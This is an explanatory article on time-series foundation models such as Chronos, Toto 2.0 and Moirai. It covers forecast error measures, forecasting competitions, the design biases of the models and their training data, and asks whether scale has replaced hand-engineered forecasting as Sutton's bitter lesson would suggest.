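# Time-series foundation models and the bitter lesson: has scale replaced hand-engineered forecasting?

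## Forecasting, foundation models and the bitter lesson

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as the hourly load on a power grid, a patient's heart rate, or the number of loaves a bakery sells each day. Forecasting means predicting the next values, ideally with an estimate of how far off they could be. Shops use forecasts to decide how much stock to order, and grid operators use them to decide which power stations to run. For most of the field's history, forecasters fitted a small model to each series or, later, one larger model to a single company's collection of related series.

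A time-series foundation model (TSFM) is a newer kind of forecaster, a large neural network pretrained on many series, often from unrelated sources such as web traffic, weather and electricity use, and then applied to series it has not seen. A forecast is called zero-shot when the model predicts a new series without changes to its weights. Well-known TSFMs include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto.

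The idea comes from language and image processing, where large pretrained models have replaced most earlier methods. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, describe the same shift now reaching time series, but write that a working prediction system still takes "intensive feature engineering, model selection, and domain-specific tuning". Feature engineering means designing a model's inputs by hand, such as last week's value, a rolling average or a flag for public holidays. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, which makes the foundation model Chronos, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much manual work remains.

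### A forecast and its score

Suppose a bakery is open from Wednesday to Saturday and counts the loaves it sells. At the end of the second week, the owner wants a forecast for the third.

| Loaves | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
| Week 2 | 24 | 22 | 34 | 44 |
| Week 3, seasonal naive forecast | 24 | 22 | 34 | 44 |
| Week 3, some model's forecast | 26 | 24 | 36 | 46 |
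| Week 3, actual sales | 27 | 26 | 37 | 50 |

The model receives eight past values (the context length) and predicts four future values (the horizon). The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, here one trading week. Most forecasting studies include it because it takes almost no computation and is surprisingly hard to beat on some data.

Seasonal naive misses by 3, 4, 3 and 6 loaves, and the model misses by 1, 2, 1 and 4. The averages of these misses, 4 and 2, are the mean absolute errors. They work for comparing two forecasts of one series, but an error of two loaves matters less to a shop that sells three thousand. Dividing each error by the actual sales adjusts for this, but it fails on days when the shop sells nothing. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, therefore proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE,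 which divides by the error that a naive forecast would have made within the known history.

The usual baseline for a seasonal series is seasonal naive. In week 2 it would have missed by 4, 0, 4 and 4 loaves, an average of 3. The model's MASE is therefore 2 / 3, or 0.67, and seasonal naive's MASE in week 3 is 4 / 3, or 1.33. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so the model's error was half that of seasonal naive. Benchmarks often report this last ratio, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

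This distinction causes real confusion. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a documentation page for a forecasting software library, describes a MASE of 0.8 as 20% better than seasonal naive. Read that way, the bakery model's MASE would imply a 33% improvement, but the true improvement in week 3 is 50%, because the baseline did worse that week than it had in the history. Hyndman and Koehler's original denominator uses the plain naive forecast, in which tomorrow equals today. Over the bakery's first eight values, that forecast misses by a total of 60 loaves in seven steps, or about 8.6 per step. With this denominator the model's MASE drops to 0.23, although the forecast is unchanged and its ratio to seasonal naive is still 0.5. A method with a MASE above 1 can still be competitive. The textbook chapter *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly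 data, since the numerator covers forecasts several steps ahead and the denominator only one.

Absolute errors can also be misleading when a product sells nothing on most days. A forecast of zero every day can minimise the mean absolute error, but it is useless for ordering stock. Squared errors avoid this because the mean, not the median, minimises them.

All of these measures grade a single number per day. Many models now give a quantile forecast, a set of levels that sales should fall below with stated probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole forecast distribution using a penalty at each quantile, and lower is better. At the 90% level, each loaf sold above the predicted level is penalized nine times as heavily as each loaf by which sales fall short of it. fabletools' *percentile_score*, a manual page from a forecasting package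 for the statistics language R, defines CRPS as twice the total of these penalties over all quantiles.

Two forecasts for the bakery's third Saturday show what CRPS rewards. One predicts sales of exactly 46 loaves, and the other gives even odds to 42 and 50. If the shop sells 50, the first forecast scores 4, its absolute error, and the second scores 2. If the shop sells 46, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 2. Lower scores are better, so CRPS rewards a sharp forecast when it is right and penalizes it heavily when it is wrong.

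### Sutton's lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "by a large margin". The price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they improve their systems by building in human knowledge of the problem. This works for the length of a project, but it makes a system more complicated and less able to use extra computation. Its progress flattens out, and eventually a simpler method that can use the added computation overtakes it.

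Sutton names two general methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows, search (systematically trying out possibilities) and learning. A computer using deep search beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About twenty years later, programs using search and self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on phonemes and the anatomy of the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later outperformed those models with even less built-in knowledge. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure they have already discovered.

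Sutton's essay is a generalisation from a few histories he chose, and forecasting is not among them. He doesn't specify how long the long run is. He also grants that human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a hand-built forecaster that wins today does not refute him. Evidence against his argument would be a field where computation keeps growing, researchers know how to use it, and hand-built methods still keep pace. Sutton also treats computation as the scarce resource, but in forecasting it is very often data. A shop that opened two years ago has records of only two Christmases, however much computing power it has. Pretraining is an attempt to get around this by learning from other series.

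### Vision, the comparison case

People who ask whether scale has replaced hand-engineered forecasting usually have the history of image recognition in mind. Until about 2012, most image recognition systems worked in two stages. First, a program written by researchers turned an image into descriptors, numbers that summarised its edges and shapes. The best-known method, SIFT, picked out distinctive spots in an image and recorded how brightness changed around each one. A fairly simple classifier then learned to tell cats from lorries using those numbers.

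In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network that learned its own features from the raw pixels of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the best rival system. Within a few years, competitive systems no longer used hand-designed descriptors. Sutton wrote that the networks in use at the time of his essay had only convolution (the assumption that the same local pattern can appear anywhere in a picture) and a few kinds of invariance built in.

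Google's Vision Transformer of 2020 mostly dropped even convolution, and cuts an image into patches instead. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images, but overtook them after pretraining on tens or hundreds of millions. OpenAI's CLIP, in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images and could then sort photographs into categories it had not been specifically trained to recognize. Convolution's built-in assumption helped until there was enough data to learn it, and whether time series have an equivalent of those hundreds of millions of images is disputed.

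### Forecasting before pretraining

Traditional forecasting models are much smaller. Exponential smoothing predicts with a weighted average of past values that gives older values progressively less weight. With a smoothing weight of one half, today's value gets a weight of 1/2, yesterday's 1/4 and the day before's 1/8. Fuller versions estimate trend and seasonality in a similar way. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model first takes differences between neighbouring values if the series drifts, then predicts the next value from a few recent values and forecast errors.

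Economists extended the second idea to several series at once in the vector autoregression, where each variable depends on the recent past of all of them. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that a model with p series and L past steps has p²L coefficients. With four past steps, three series require 36 coefficients and a hundred series require 40,000, far too many to estimate from a few decades of quarterly figures. Forecasters therefore make assumptions, for instance that most coefficients are zero or that a few hidden factors drive everything. These assumptions use human knowledge to make up for missing data, and they have benefits besides accuracy. Chen and Wang stress that the classical tools for testing hypotheses and tracing the effect of an economic shock do not carry over directly to many modern forecasters.

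Boosted trees, a method from machine learning, are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors left by those before it. The method has no built-in representation of time, so a person supplies one by arranging the data in a table. Each row is a day to be forecast, and the columns hold sales a week earlier, average sales over the past month, the price, the weekday and whether the day is a holiday. The learning method is general, as Sutton recommends, but people use their own knowledge to choose the columns.

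The M competitions, a series of public contests that Spyros Makridakis began around 1980, tested these approaches on the same data. M4 ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. The results in the organisers' summary, the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, mostly seem to favour the older statistical methods. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 combined several mostly statistical methods. Six entries used machine learning alone. All six were less accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing and was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark.

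The result was very different two years later in M5, which asked for daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, 28 days ahead, with prices, promotions and a calendar of events supplied. Including totals by store, state and department, there were 42,840 series to forecast. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the winning entry's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best of their 24 benchmarks, a version of exponential smoothing. Most of the leading teams whose methods they could examine used LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, and trained it across many products at once. Third place went to an average of 43 neural networks. The organisers called M5 the first of their competitions in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and clearly better than every statistical benchmark.

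The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, which fits Sutton's argument. But Im's entry used 220 tree models, averaging six for each series, and all of them were trained on hand-designed features for past sales, prices, promotions, special events and the calendar. The third-place neural networks used about a hundred such features.

Only 415 of 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the exponential-smoothing benchmark, a method from the middle of the twentieth century. Nearly two thirds failed to beat seasonal naive. The top 50 entries improved on the benchmark by 40% on average for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products, the level at which a store manager places orders. The contest weighted each series by its revenue, and Im's entry came 13th in a comparison that counted every series equally.

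### What "lagging behind vision" means

Mainstream image recognition no longer uses hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT, which can't compete with modern vision models. Forecasting lags in the sense that simple baselines and task-specific models (statistical, tree-based or neural models fitted only to the data of the problem at hand) are still competitive, and a careful user tries them before adopting a pretrained network. Even so, pretrained forecasters can be good, and on many tasks they are the best option available.

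The March 2026 blog post *On foundation models for time series* reports that traditional baselines matched or beat the foundation models on 17 of the 100 forecasting tasks in fev-bench, a public benchmark. These baselines were statistical models and boosted trees using past values. The benchmark did not include task-specific neural networks, so the count could well be higher with them. The post contrasts this with language, where no one still uses n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

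Seventeen in a hundred is a minority, though, and a tie can occur without any weakness in the large model. Daily exchange rates move so nearly at random that repeating the last value is close to the best possible forecast. A giant network and a one-line formula tie on such a series because there is nothing left to learn, and more scale will not separate them. Language has no large class of texts like that. A tie is evidence against pretraining only if one can show that the series had a predictable pattern and the large model missed it.

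It is also unsettled how much knowledge of time series should be built into pretrained models. Chronos treats forecasting rather like language, while its successor, Chronos-Bolt, has a design better suited to numerical series. According to the NeurIPS talk *Understanding the Bitter Lesson in Time Series Foundation Models*, Chronos-Bolt does better on classical benchmarks but worse than Chronos on chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences lead to very different paths. If Sutton's essay is right, the advantage of the built-in design should fade as models and data grow, but a comparison of two models can't show whether it will.

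Has scale done for forecasting what it did for vision, and if not, is the obstacle temporary? The answer depends partly on how a pretrained forecaster turns past values into a forecast, what its developers train it on, and whether public benchmarks reliably show progress. It also depends on whether error falls as models grow, why much smaller models keep up, and what longer histories, fine-tuning (further training on the target task) and extra computing add. Forecasting also poses difficulties that images may not share to the same degree. Much of what moves a series, such as a price cut or a storm, is not recorded in the series, and a heartbeat and a sales record may have little structure in common. Labels, which were central to ImageNet, play a different role in forecasting because the later values of a series provide the right answers. Meanwhile, the task-specific models that large pretrained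 models have to beat are improving too, now that software agents have begun to build them.

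## How a pretrained forecaster turns past values into a forecast

In June 2026 Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, released Toto 2.0, a family of five forecasting models with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. All five share one design, which *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes in enough detail to follow a single series through it. Datadog trained the models on its own monitoring data and on synthetic series, so a suitable example is the number of requests a website receives per second, recorded once a minute. It usually stays near 100 but occasionally jumps to 5,000.

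### From raw numbers to patches

Neural networks train poorly when some inputs are thousands of times larger than others, so the first step subtracts a typical level from each value and divides by a typical spread. If the level is 100 and the spread 20, a value of 110 becomes 0.5 and the jump to 5,000 becomes 245. Toto 2.0 computes the level and spread causally, using only values up to the point in question. An average over the whole training series would leak information about the future, because a large later jump would shrink every value before it. Salesforce's *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the level and spread from the first 30% of each training series and throws out series whose remaining 70% looks too different. This filter probably also removes some abrupt changes that a forecaster ought to learn from.

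A value of 245 is still far larger than the everyday values of about 0.5, so Toto 2.0 applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh(z) = log(z + √(z² + 1)). This function barely changes numbers close to zero and compresses large ones like a logarithm, while keeping their sign. It turns 0.5 into 0.48 and 245 into 6.2, so the jump is now 13 times the size of an ordinary fluctuation instead of 490 times. The network forecasts on this compressed scale, and a last step converts the result back into requests per second.

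Next, the program cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values. A history of 4,096 minutes, nearly three days, becomes 128 patches, and a small network turns each patch into a vector (a list of 2,048 numbers in the largest model). Patches save computation because Toto 2.0 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and the computation in a transformer's attention layers grows with the square of the number of tokens (here, patches). With 128 patches, it needs about a thousandth of the comparisons that 4,096 single values would require. The first Toto used patches of 64 values. Halving the patch size let the new model represent finer detail but required more computation.

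An attention layer updates each patch's vector with a weighted mix of other patches' vectors, and the network computes the weights from the contents of the patches. The patch for this morning can therefore draw mostly on yesterday morning's, although nobody programs in that a day has 1,440 minutes. Some layers mix patches from different times in one series, with information passing only from earlier patches to later ones. Others mix patches covering the same period from related series, such as the processor load and memory use of the server behind the website. These series could also include prices or outdoor temperatures.

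### Nine quantiles and the pinball loss

For each future minute the network outputs nine numbers, its estimates of the 10%, 20% and so on up to the 90% quantile. Training minimises the pinball loss. For an outcome y, a quantile level τ and a forecast q, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose the model forecasts a 90% quantile of 120 requests for some minute. If 100 arrive, the forecast was 20 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If 150 arrive, it was 30 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 30 = 27.

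This lopsided penalty makes the number a 90% quantile. Raising the forecast by one request adds 0.1 to the loss each time the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.9 each time the outcome lands above it. These changes balance when outcomes fall below the forecast nine times as often as above, which is 90% of the time. At the 50% level the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. Training averages the loss over all nine levels. CRPS adds up the same penalties, so the network trains on nearly the same quantity used to score forecasts in benchmarks.

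The first Toto instead output the parameters of a mixture of Student-t distributions, which are bell curves with heavy tails. That became numerically unstable as Datadog tried to build larger models. Salesforce made a similar switch with Moirai, and Liu and colleagues measured its effect with the data and architecture held fixed. MASE relative to seasonal naive fell from 0.85 to 0.744, the largest drop in MASE from any single change they tested, and relative CRPS fell from 0.58 to 0.553. The change fits Sutton's advice, since a person no longer chooses the shape of the forecast distribution.

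Quantiles are also limited because they describe each minute separately. An engineer who needs the 90% level for an hour's total requests cannot add up the sixty per-minute 90% levels, since that would assume all sixty minutes are high together.

### Forecasting patch by patch or all at once

The first version of Toto forecast one patch, appended it to the history as if it were observed data, and then forecast the next. With patches of 64 values, a forecast of 1,024 minutes took 16 runs of the network, one after another. This is autoregressive decoding, which language models also use to generate text.

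Errors compound in this scheme because the input doesn't distinguish forecast patches from observed ones. Suppose a series grows by 5% per patch and the network forecasts 6%. The first forecast is less than 1% too high, but each later forecast builds on the errors before it, and the sixteenth is about 16% too high.

Feeding forecasts back into the network can also lose their uncertainty. The network outputs nine quantiles but needs one history to continue from, and the simplest fix, appending only the median, discards the other eight. Moirai 2.0 instead appends each quantile to its own copy of the history, gets nine new quantiles from each copy, and reduces the 81 candidates to nine. It also forecasts several patches per run, so it needs fewer rounds. Even so, on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, it ranked 4th at short horizons, 6th at medium and 8th at long ones. Compounding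 errors could explain this decline, though a rank also depends on how well the other models do.

Toto 2.0 forecasts the whole horizon in one pass through the network. To forecast 768 minutes, it adds 24 blank patches after the history, each with a mask that marks its values as missing, and the network outputs quantiles for all 24. Datadog trained the network by hiding random runs of 1 to 16 consecutive patches, a method adapted from an earlier model called TiRex. The loss compares the forecast for each hidden patch directly with the real values, so the network learns to forecast up to 16 patches ahead without relying on its own earlier predictions.

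Single-pass forecasts can also go wrong at long range. Khwaja and colleagues found them stable up to about 768 steps on artificial signals. For longer horizons, they forecast in blocks, treating the medians of one block as data for the next. Errors then compound somewhat, but over far fewer rounds. Patch-by-patch models still have one practical advantage when users extend a forecast bit by bit, because the network can store its computations on the history and reuse them. This made Moirai 2.0 up to 17 times faster on very long forecasts.

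### The judgement that remains

Toto 2.0 has no hand-engineered inputs such as a holiday flag or a column for last week's value, but people still made many decisions about its design. They chose to compress large jumps, output nine quantiles, and cap forecasts at a set distance beyond the range of the history. An automated search set other parts of the design, including the proportions of the training data. It covered 17 numerical settings and several either-or choices, roughly 10¹⁹ combinations on a modest grid. Datadog ran the search on a 10-million-parameter model and used the best settings for all five sizes.

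Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, so using it to replace a designer's intuition fits his essay. But people chose the options to search and the target, which was accuracy on GIFT-Eval's validation data. A search like this finds the design that suits the kinds of series in the benchmark, at the scale of the test model. That design may not suit other series or much more data, and the best evidence on this comes from two Amazon models.

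### Chronos and Chronos-Bolt

Amazon's Chronos, from 2024, scales a series, assigns each value to one of a fixed set of bins, and treats each bin as a token, like a word. An existing language-model architecture, T5, then learns to predict the next token. Its loss is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gave the correct bin. To forecast, Chronos samples many continuations of the series, generating them one value at a time.

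Forecasters had good reasons to dislike this. Nearby numbers ought to have similar representations, but in Chronos the bins for 20.1 and 20.2 start out as unrelated as two random words. Chronos-Bolt, the successor, corrected this and several other things. The NeurIPS talk sets the two designs side by side:

| | Chronos | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one value per token | patches of several values |
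| Representation of values | a separate learned vector for each bin | a continuous function of the values |
| Loss | cross-entropy | quantile (pinball) loss |
| Decoding | one value at a time | many future steps at once |
| Longest history | 512 values | 2,048 values |

The corrections worked on standard tests. Amazon's Hugging Face model card, *chronos bolt mini*, reports better accuracy than Chronos across 27 datasets, with forecasts up to 250 times faster.

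Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos on 135 chaotic systems. They chose these partly because so much public data has gone into pretraining that unseen test data is hard to find. As far as they knew, no developer had trained a foundation model on these systems. Chronos received 512 past values of each series and had to forecast the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Chronos did about as well as the best of the neural networks they trained specifically on those 512 values, and better than the rest.

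A year later, *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) added Chronos-Bolt and other pretrained models, and measured how long each forecast stayed within a fixed error limit. Chronos lasted 1.68 Lyapunov times, Google's TimesFM 1.07, and Chronos-Bolt 0.79, the shortest of the models compared. Adding noise equal to 10% of a series' normal variation narrowed the gap between Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which then lasted 0.89 and 0.71.

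They also tested a much simpler method, which takes the last few values, finds the most similar stretch earlier in the history, and copies whatever came next. It lasted 2.17 Lyapunov times, longer than any of the pretrained models. Chaotic systems never repeat exactly, but they often pass close to an earlier state and then follow nearly the same path for a while. Zhang and Gilpin had already found that Chronos often works in a similar way, by copying from its history, although with short histories it beat the copying rule. Their tests on other physical data, each with a 50-step forecast, gave a more mixed picture:

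| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | Copying | Chronos | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.567 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.349 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.961 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.752 |

Chronos was clearly ahead of Chronos-Bolt, the model that was supposed to improve on it, on three kinds of data from outside the standard benchmarks: the 135 chaotic systems, the circuits and the oscillators. Chronos-Bolt was better on heartbeats, but on both heartbeats and turbulence the errors varied so much between test segments that the differences are not very reliable.

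### Three choices and the biases they cause

The released models differ in several ways at once, so these scores don't show which change hurt performance. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), who include developers of both models, tried to separate the causes in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. They compared Chronos and Chronos-Bolt because both use the T5 architecture and have similar sizes and training data. They also trained a version of Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1 to study the other choices without the effect of patching.

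**Patch size.** Long patches favour slow movements over fast ones. Yu and colleagues fed Chronos-Bolt the sum of a slow wave and one about fifteen times faster. The model continued both waves with patches of 1 value but largely lost the fast one with patches of 16. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that slow and fast patches are converted into nearly perpendicular vectors, and they measured much larger attention scores for the slow ones. They also searched 10,000 series from Chronos's training data for the earlier stretch that best matched the last 64 values, with matches starting only at patch boundaries. The best match got worse as the patches got longer. The bias is useful when the fast movement is noise, and longer patches gave better forecasts on a wave with many outliers.

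The problem mostly vanished when the fast wave completed a whole number of cycles within each slow one. This matters for Toto 2.0, whose patches are twice as long as Chronos-Bolt's. Khwaja and colleagues illustrate its long-range stability with a signal made of waves that repeat every 500, 100 and 20 steps, and the larger models continue all three. Each shorter period divides evenly into the longer ones, so by Yu and colleagues' account this signal is an easy case.

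**Discrete or continuous values.** Chronos has a separate vector for each bin, so it learns only imperfectly that neighbouring numbers are close. Yu and colleagues measured the angles, distances and lengths of the vectors in Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, and the attention weights on 1,000 real series. Chronos put most of its weight on a few closely matching points, which makes copying easy, while Chronos-Bolt spread its weight more evenly. The researchers then scaled down the values in half of each history in 15 real datasets. As the difference in scale grew, the models with continuous representations got worse at forecasting the small-scale pattern.

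Copying can also cause errors. On a wave that grew and then shrank, Chronos matched the shrinking end to the similar-looking start and forecast growth, whereas Chronos-Bolt correctly forecast further decline. When the researchers removed the growing part, Chronos did as well as Chronos-Bolt.

**Loss.** A model minimizes squared error by forecasting the mean, pinball loss at the 50% level by forecasting the median, and cross-entropy by giving every outcome its correct probability. Researchers tested the effect on a series that alternated between 0 and 1 every five steps, adding more and more random flips. While the pattern was regular, all the models continued it. Once it was random, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt drifted towards the middle, a value that never occurs, but Chronos kept forecasting 0 or 1. Drifting to the middle flattens the oscillations of a chaotic system, as Zhang and Gilpin saw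 in several models. For a stock order, the middle may be exactly right. The test covered only the central forecast, and a quantile model can still show through its outer quantiles that both 0 and 1 are likely.

### More data and different data

Yu and colleagues relate this to the bitter lesson, because developers usually adjust a design until it wins on current benchmarks with the data and computation they have now. The best design for a fixed amount of data and computation is probably not the best one when both grow exponentially, and they think the principles for building models that can absorb that growth are much less well understood. Long patches, continuous representations and a regression loss (one that scores numerical distance) all make intuitive sense to a forecaster, but all three can hurt performance on data unlike the benchmarks.

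Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2026) express this as a scaling law with two terms in the slides for their ICLR talk, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. One term falls as scale increases. The other is a floor that remains at any scale and includes noise in the data, the biases of the design, and goals that no single model can meet together. If that is right, a model with the wrong biases would stop improving at a higher error than necessary.

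The evidence only partly supports this. The chaos tests compare two models of similar size, so they don't show whether Chronos-Bolt's lead on ordinary series would shrink with scale. Testing that would require training both designs at several sizes on growing amounts of data, including chaotic series. Zhang and Gilpin's first study hints at a real conflict between the two kinds of series, because further training on chaotic systems made Chronos worse on its original data. But networks often get worse on old data when they train only on new data, and training on both together might avoid this.

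Chronos's win doesn't quite show that general learning beats built-in knowledge. Chronos assumes less about numbers, but it was beaten by a short copying rule closely related to a method that George Sugihara and Robert May published in 1990.

The three biases probably differ in how much computation can help. Patches exist mainly to save work, so developers can shorten them as computing gets cheaper, as Datadog did. More computation helps less with the choice of loss. If a series flips at random between 0 and 1, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a flat line at one half, while a realistic continuation keeps jumping between the two values, so no single line can be both, however large the model is.

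## What the models are trained on

Developers take training series from public archives, their own companies' measurements, and programs that generate artificial data. The proportions vary widely, and the leading developers disagree on whether to use public data in pretraining.

### Archives and telemetry

Most developers start from the same public collections, so rival models have often trained on much the same series. Salesforce built GIFT-Eval Pretrain to accompany the GIFT-Eval benchmark and excluded the benchmark's test data. It holds 88 datasets from 7 domains and 230 billion values, according to *Time Series as Language* (2026), and overlaps with the 67 datasets in Amazon's Chronos archive. For TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, Google added Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google Trends data up to the end of 2022, and synthetic series, according to *Foundation or Formula?*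 (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026).

Companies that run large computer systems also have telemetry, measurements that machines record automatically. Datadog trains on the processor load, memory use, response times and error rates of its own systems, and uses no customer data. Salesforce included 2.15 million of its own daily series in the training data for Moirai 2.0.

| Model | Stated size of training data | Sources |
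|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 36 million series, about 295 billion values | public archives, blends of public series, synthetic series, Salesforce telemetry |
| TimesFM-3 | more than 1 trillion values | public archives, Wikipedia, Google Trends, synthetic series |
| Toto 2.0, three larger models | 5.04 trillion values | Datadog telemetry, synthetic series |

The totals for Moirai 2.0 and Toto 2.0 measure different things. Datadog trained its larger Toto 2.0 models for 600,500 steps, each on 64 samples of 32 series with 4,096 values per series. That comes to 5.04 trillion values, so Toto 2.0's total appears to count every value that passed through the network, including repeats. Moirai 2.0's total counts the data available for training. The model was trained on 25.6 million samples, fewer than the number of series available.

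Even a fixed collection of training data is hard to measure. Salesforce researchers once put the collection that includes GIFT-Eval Pretrain at 27 billion observations, counting all the variables recorded at one moment as a single observation. Liu and colleagues count each variable separately and get 230 billion. Of the 36 million series used to train Moirai 2.0, 30 million are weighted averages of up to four series from the Chronos archive, which adds new shapes but no new measurements.

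### Why a trillion values is less than it sounds

Suppose a sensor records a server's memory use every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. Neighbouring readings are almost the same, with a correlation of, say, 0.99. If the correlation ρ fades steadily with distance in time, n readings pin down the average level about as well as this many independent ones:

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For the sensor, the formula gives 43. If the operator keeps only one reading in thirty, 288 remain, the correlation between neighbours drops to 0.74, and the formula gives 43 again. Discarding 97% of the data loses almost nothing for this purpose, but the dense record is better for learning about fast events, such as how a spike fades over half a minute.

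Between the first Toto and Toto 2.0, Datadog shifted its training mix toward slower sampling. It cut ten-second data from 78.5% to 47.1% of its telemetry and raised the share recorded every five minutes or less often from 5% to 35%. Slower sampling also lets each training window cover more time. A window of 4,096 values covers about 11 hours at ten-second intervals, too short to contain one daily cycle, but two weeks at five-minute intervals.

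Series that cover the same dates also contain overlapping information. A chain of 10,000 shops with 24 monthly sales figures each has 240,000 numbers, but the shops share holidays, weather and an economy. If the sales growth of any two shops in a given month has a correlation of 0.2, an average over N shops is only as precise as an average over N / (1 + 0.2 × (N − 1)) independent ones. That is about 5 for both 10,000 shops and ten million. If the months are independent of one another, the 240,000 numbers give an estimate of average monthly growth about as precise as 120 independent numbers would.

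The problem is worse for anything that happens once a year. Suppose sales rose by 30% in the first December and by 10% in the second, when snow closed the roads. Averaging over all the shops and both years gives a December effect of 20%, and the large number of shops makes this estimate look very precise. But it rests on only two Decembers, and the rise in the third could easily be 10% or 30% again.

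Shakoist, a forecaster who worked at the US Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, describes a real set of 1.7 million business series in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*. The series all covered the same dates, so shakoist estimates that they might contain only four yearly data points on growth. Business series also often have just 24 monthly values, and shakoist argues that the amount of data therefore won't drown out the noise as it can in language.

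The other 1,699,999 series are still useful because they show how noisy small accounts tend to be and how quickly an unusual month fades. shakoist's own model used them that way, pulling the settings for each short, noisy series towards the overall pattern. A pretraining corpus also mixes countries, industries and decades, so its series share fewer shocks than one company's do, but they still share some. Many Wikipedia and Google Trends series, for example, presumably jumped or collapsed in spring 2020 because of the same pandemic.

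A photograph of a cat in another house usually adds a different cat, sofa and light, though image data can be redundant too, since consecutive video frames barely differ and web collections contain many near-copies. Vision researchers scaled up by gathering more of the images that already existed, and people can take a billion new ones in a day. Forecasters can also gather more existing series, but they can't gather more years, because a shop has to wait a year for its next December.

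shakoist raises another doubt, about which series get into public archives at all. These are mostly series that somebody thought worth collecting, cleaning and publishing, and they are tamer than much of what a business has to forecast. A model trained on them may mainly learn that sales don't suddenly rise by 10,000%. That is useful, but forecasters used to get the same protection from a few hand-written checks.

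### Writing a series with a program

A synthetic series has no such shortage of history. A simple generator could produce daily sales from a formula like this:

sales on day t = 100 + 0.2t + 10 sin(2πt / 7) − 30 (from day 60 onwards) + random noise

The terms are a starting level, a slow upward trend, a weekly cycle, a changepoint where sales drop by 30, and noise. Before noise is added, sales are about 111 on day 56 and 83 on day 63. The program then randomly draws a new slope, cycle and changepoint to generate the next series. The ranges and probabilities it draws from are the prior, which represents the designer's beliefs about what time series tend to look like.

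KernelSynth, the synthetic data generator Amazon published with Chronos, draws random curves from Gaussian processes. Each process has a kernel, a rule for how closely the values at two times should resemble each other. KernelSynth builds its kernels by randomly adding or multiplying simpler ones for trends, local changes and seasons. Multiplying a trend kernel by a seasonal one, for instance, can produce yearly swings that grow over time. Moirai 2.0's training corpus includes a million KernelSynth series.

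The first Toto used fairly generic random processes to generate synthetic data. For Toto 2.0, Datadog adopted the generator from *TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025), which trained a forecaster only on synthetic data. This generator often produces shifting trends, abrupt changepoints and long-range dependencies. The method builds on prior-data fitted networks, which train only on data drawn from a prior. After enough draws, such a network has in effect learned to infer which generator settings could have produced a given history and to weigh the forecasts they imply.

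The forecasts therefore depend a good deal on the designer's choices. Suppose sales in the input series drop by 30 on day 60. If the designer made most changepoints in the prior permanent, the network will forecast sales at the new level. If most are temporary, the same network, trained the same way, will forecast a recovery.

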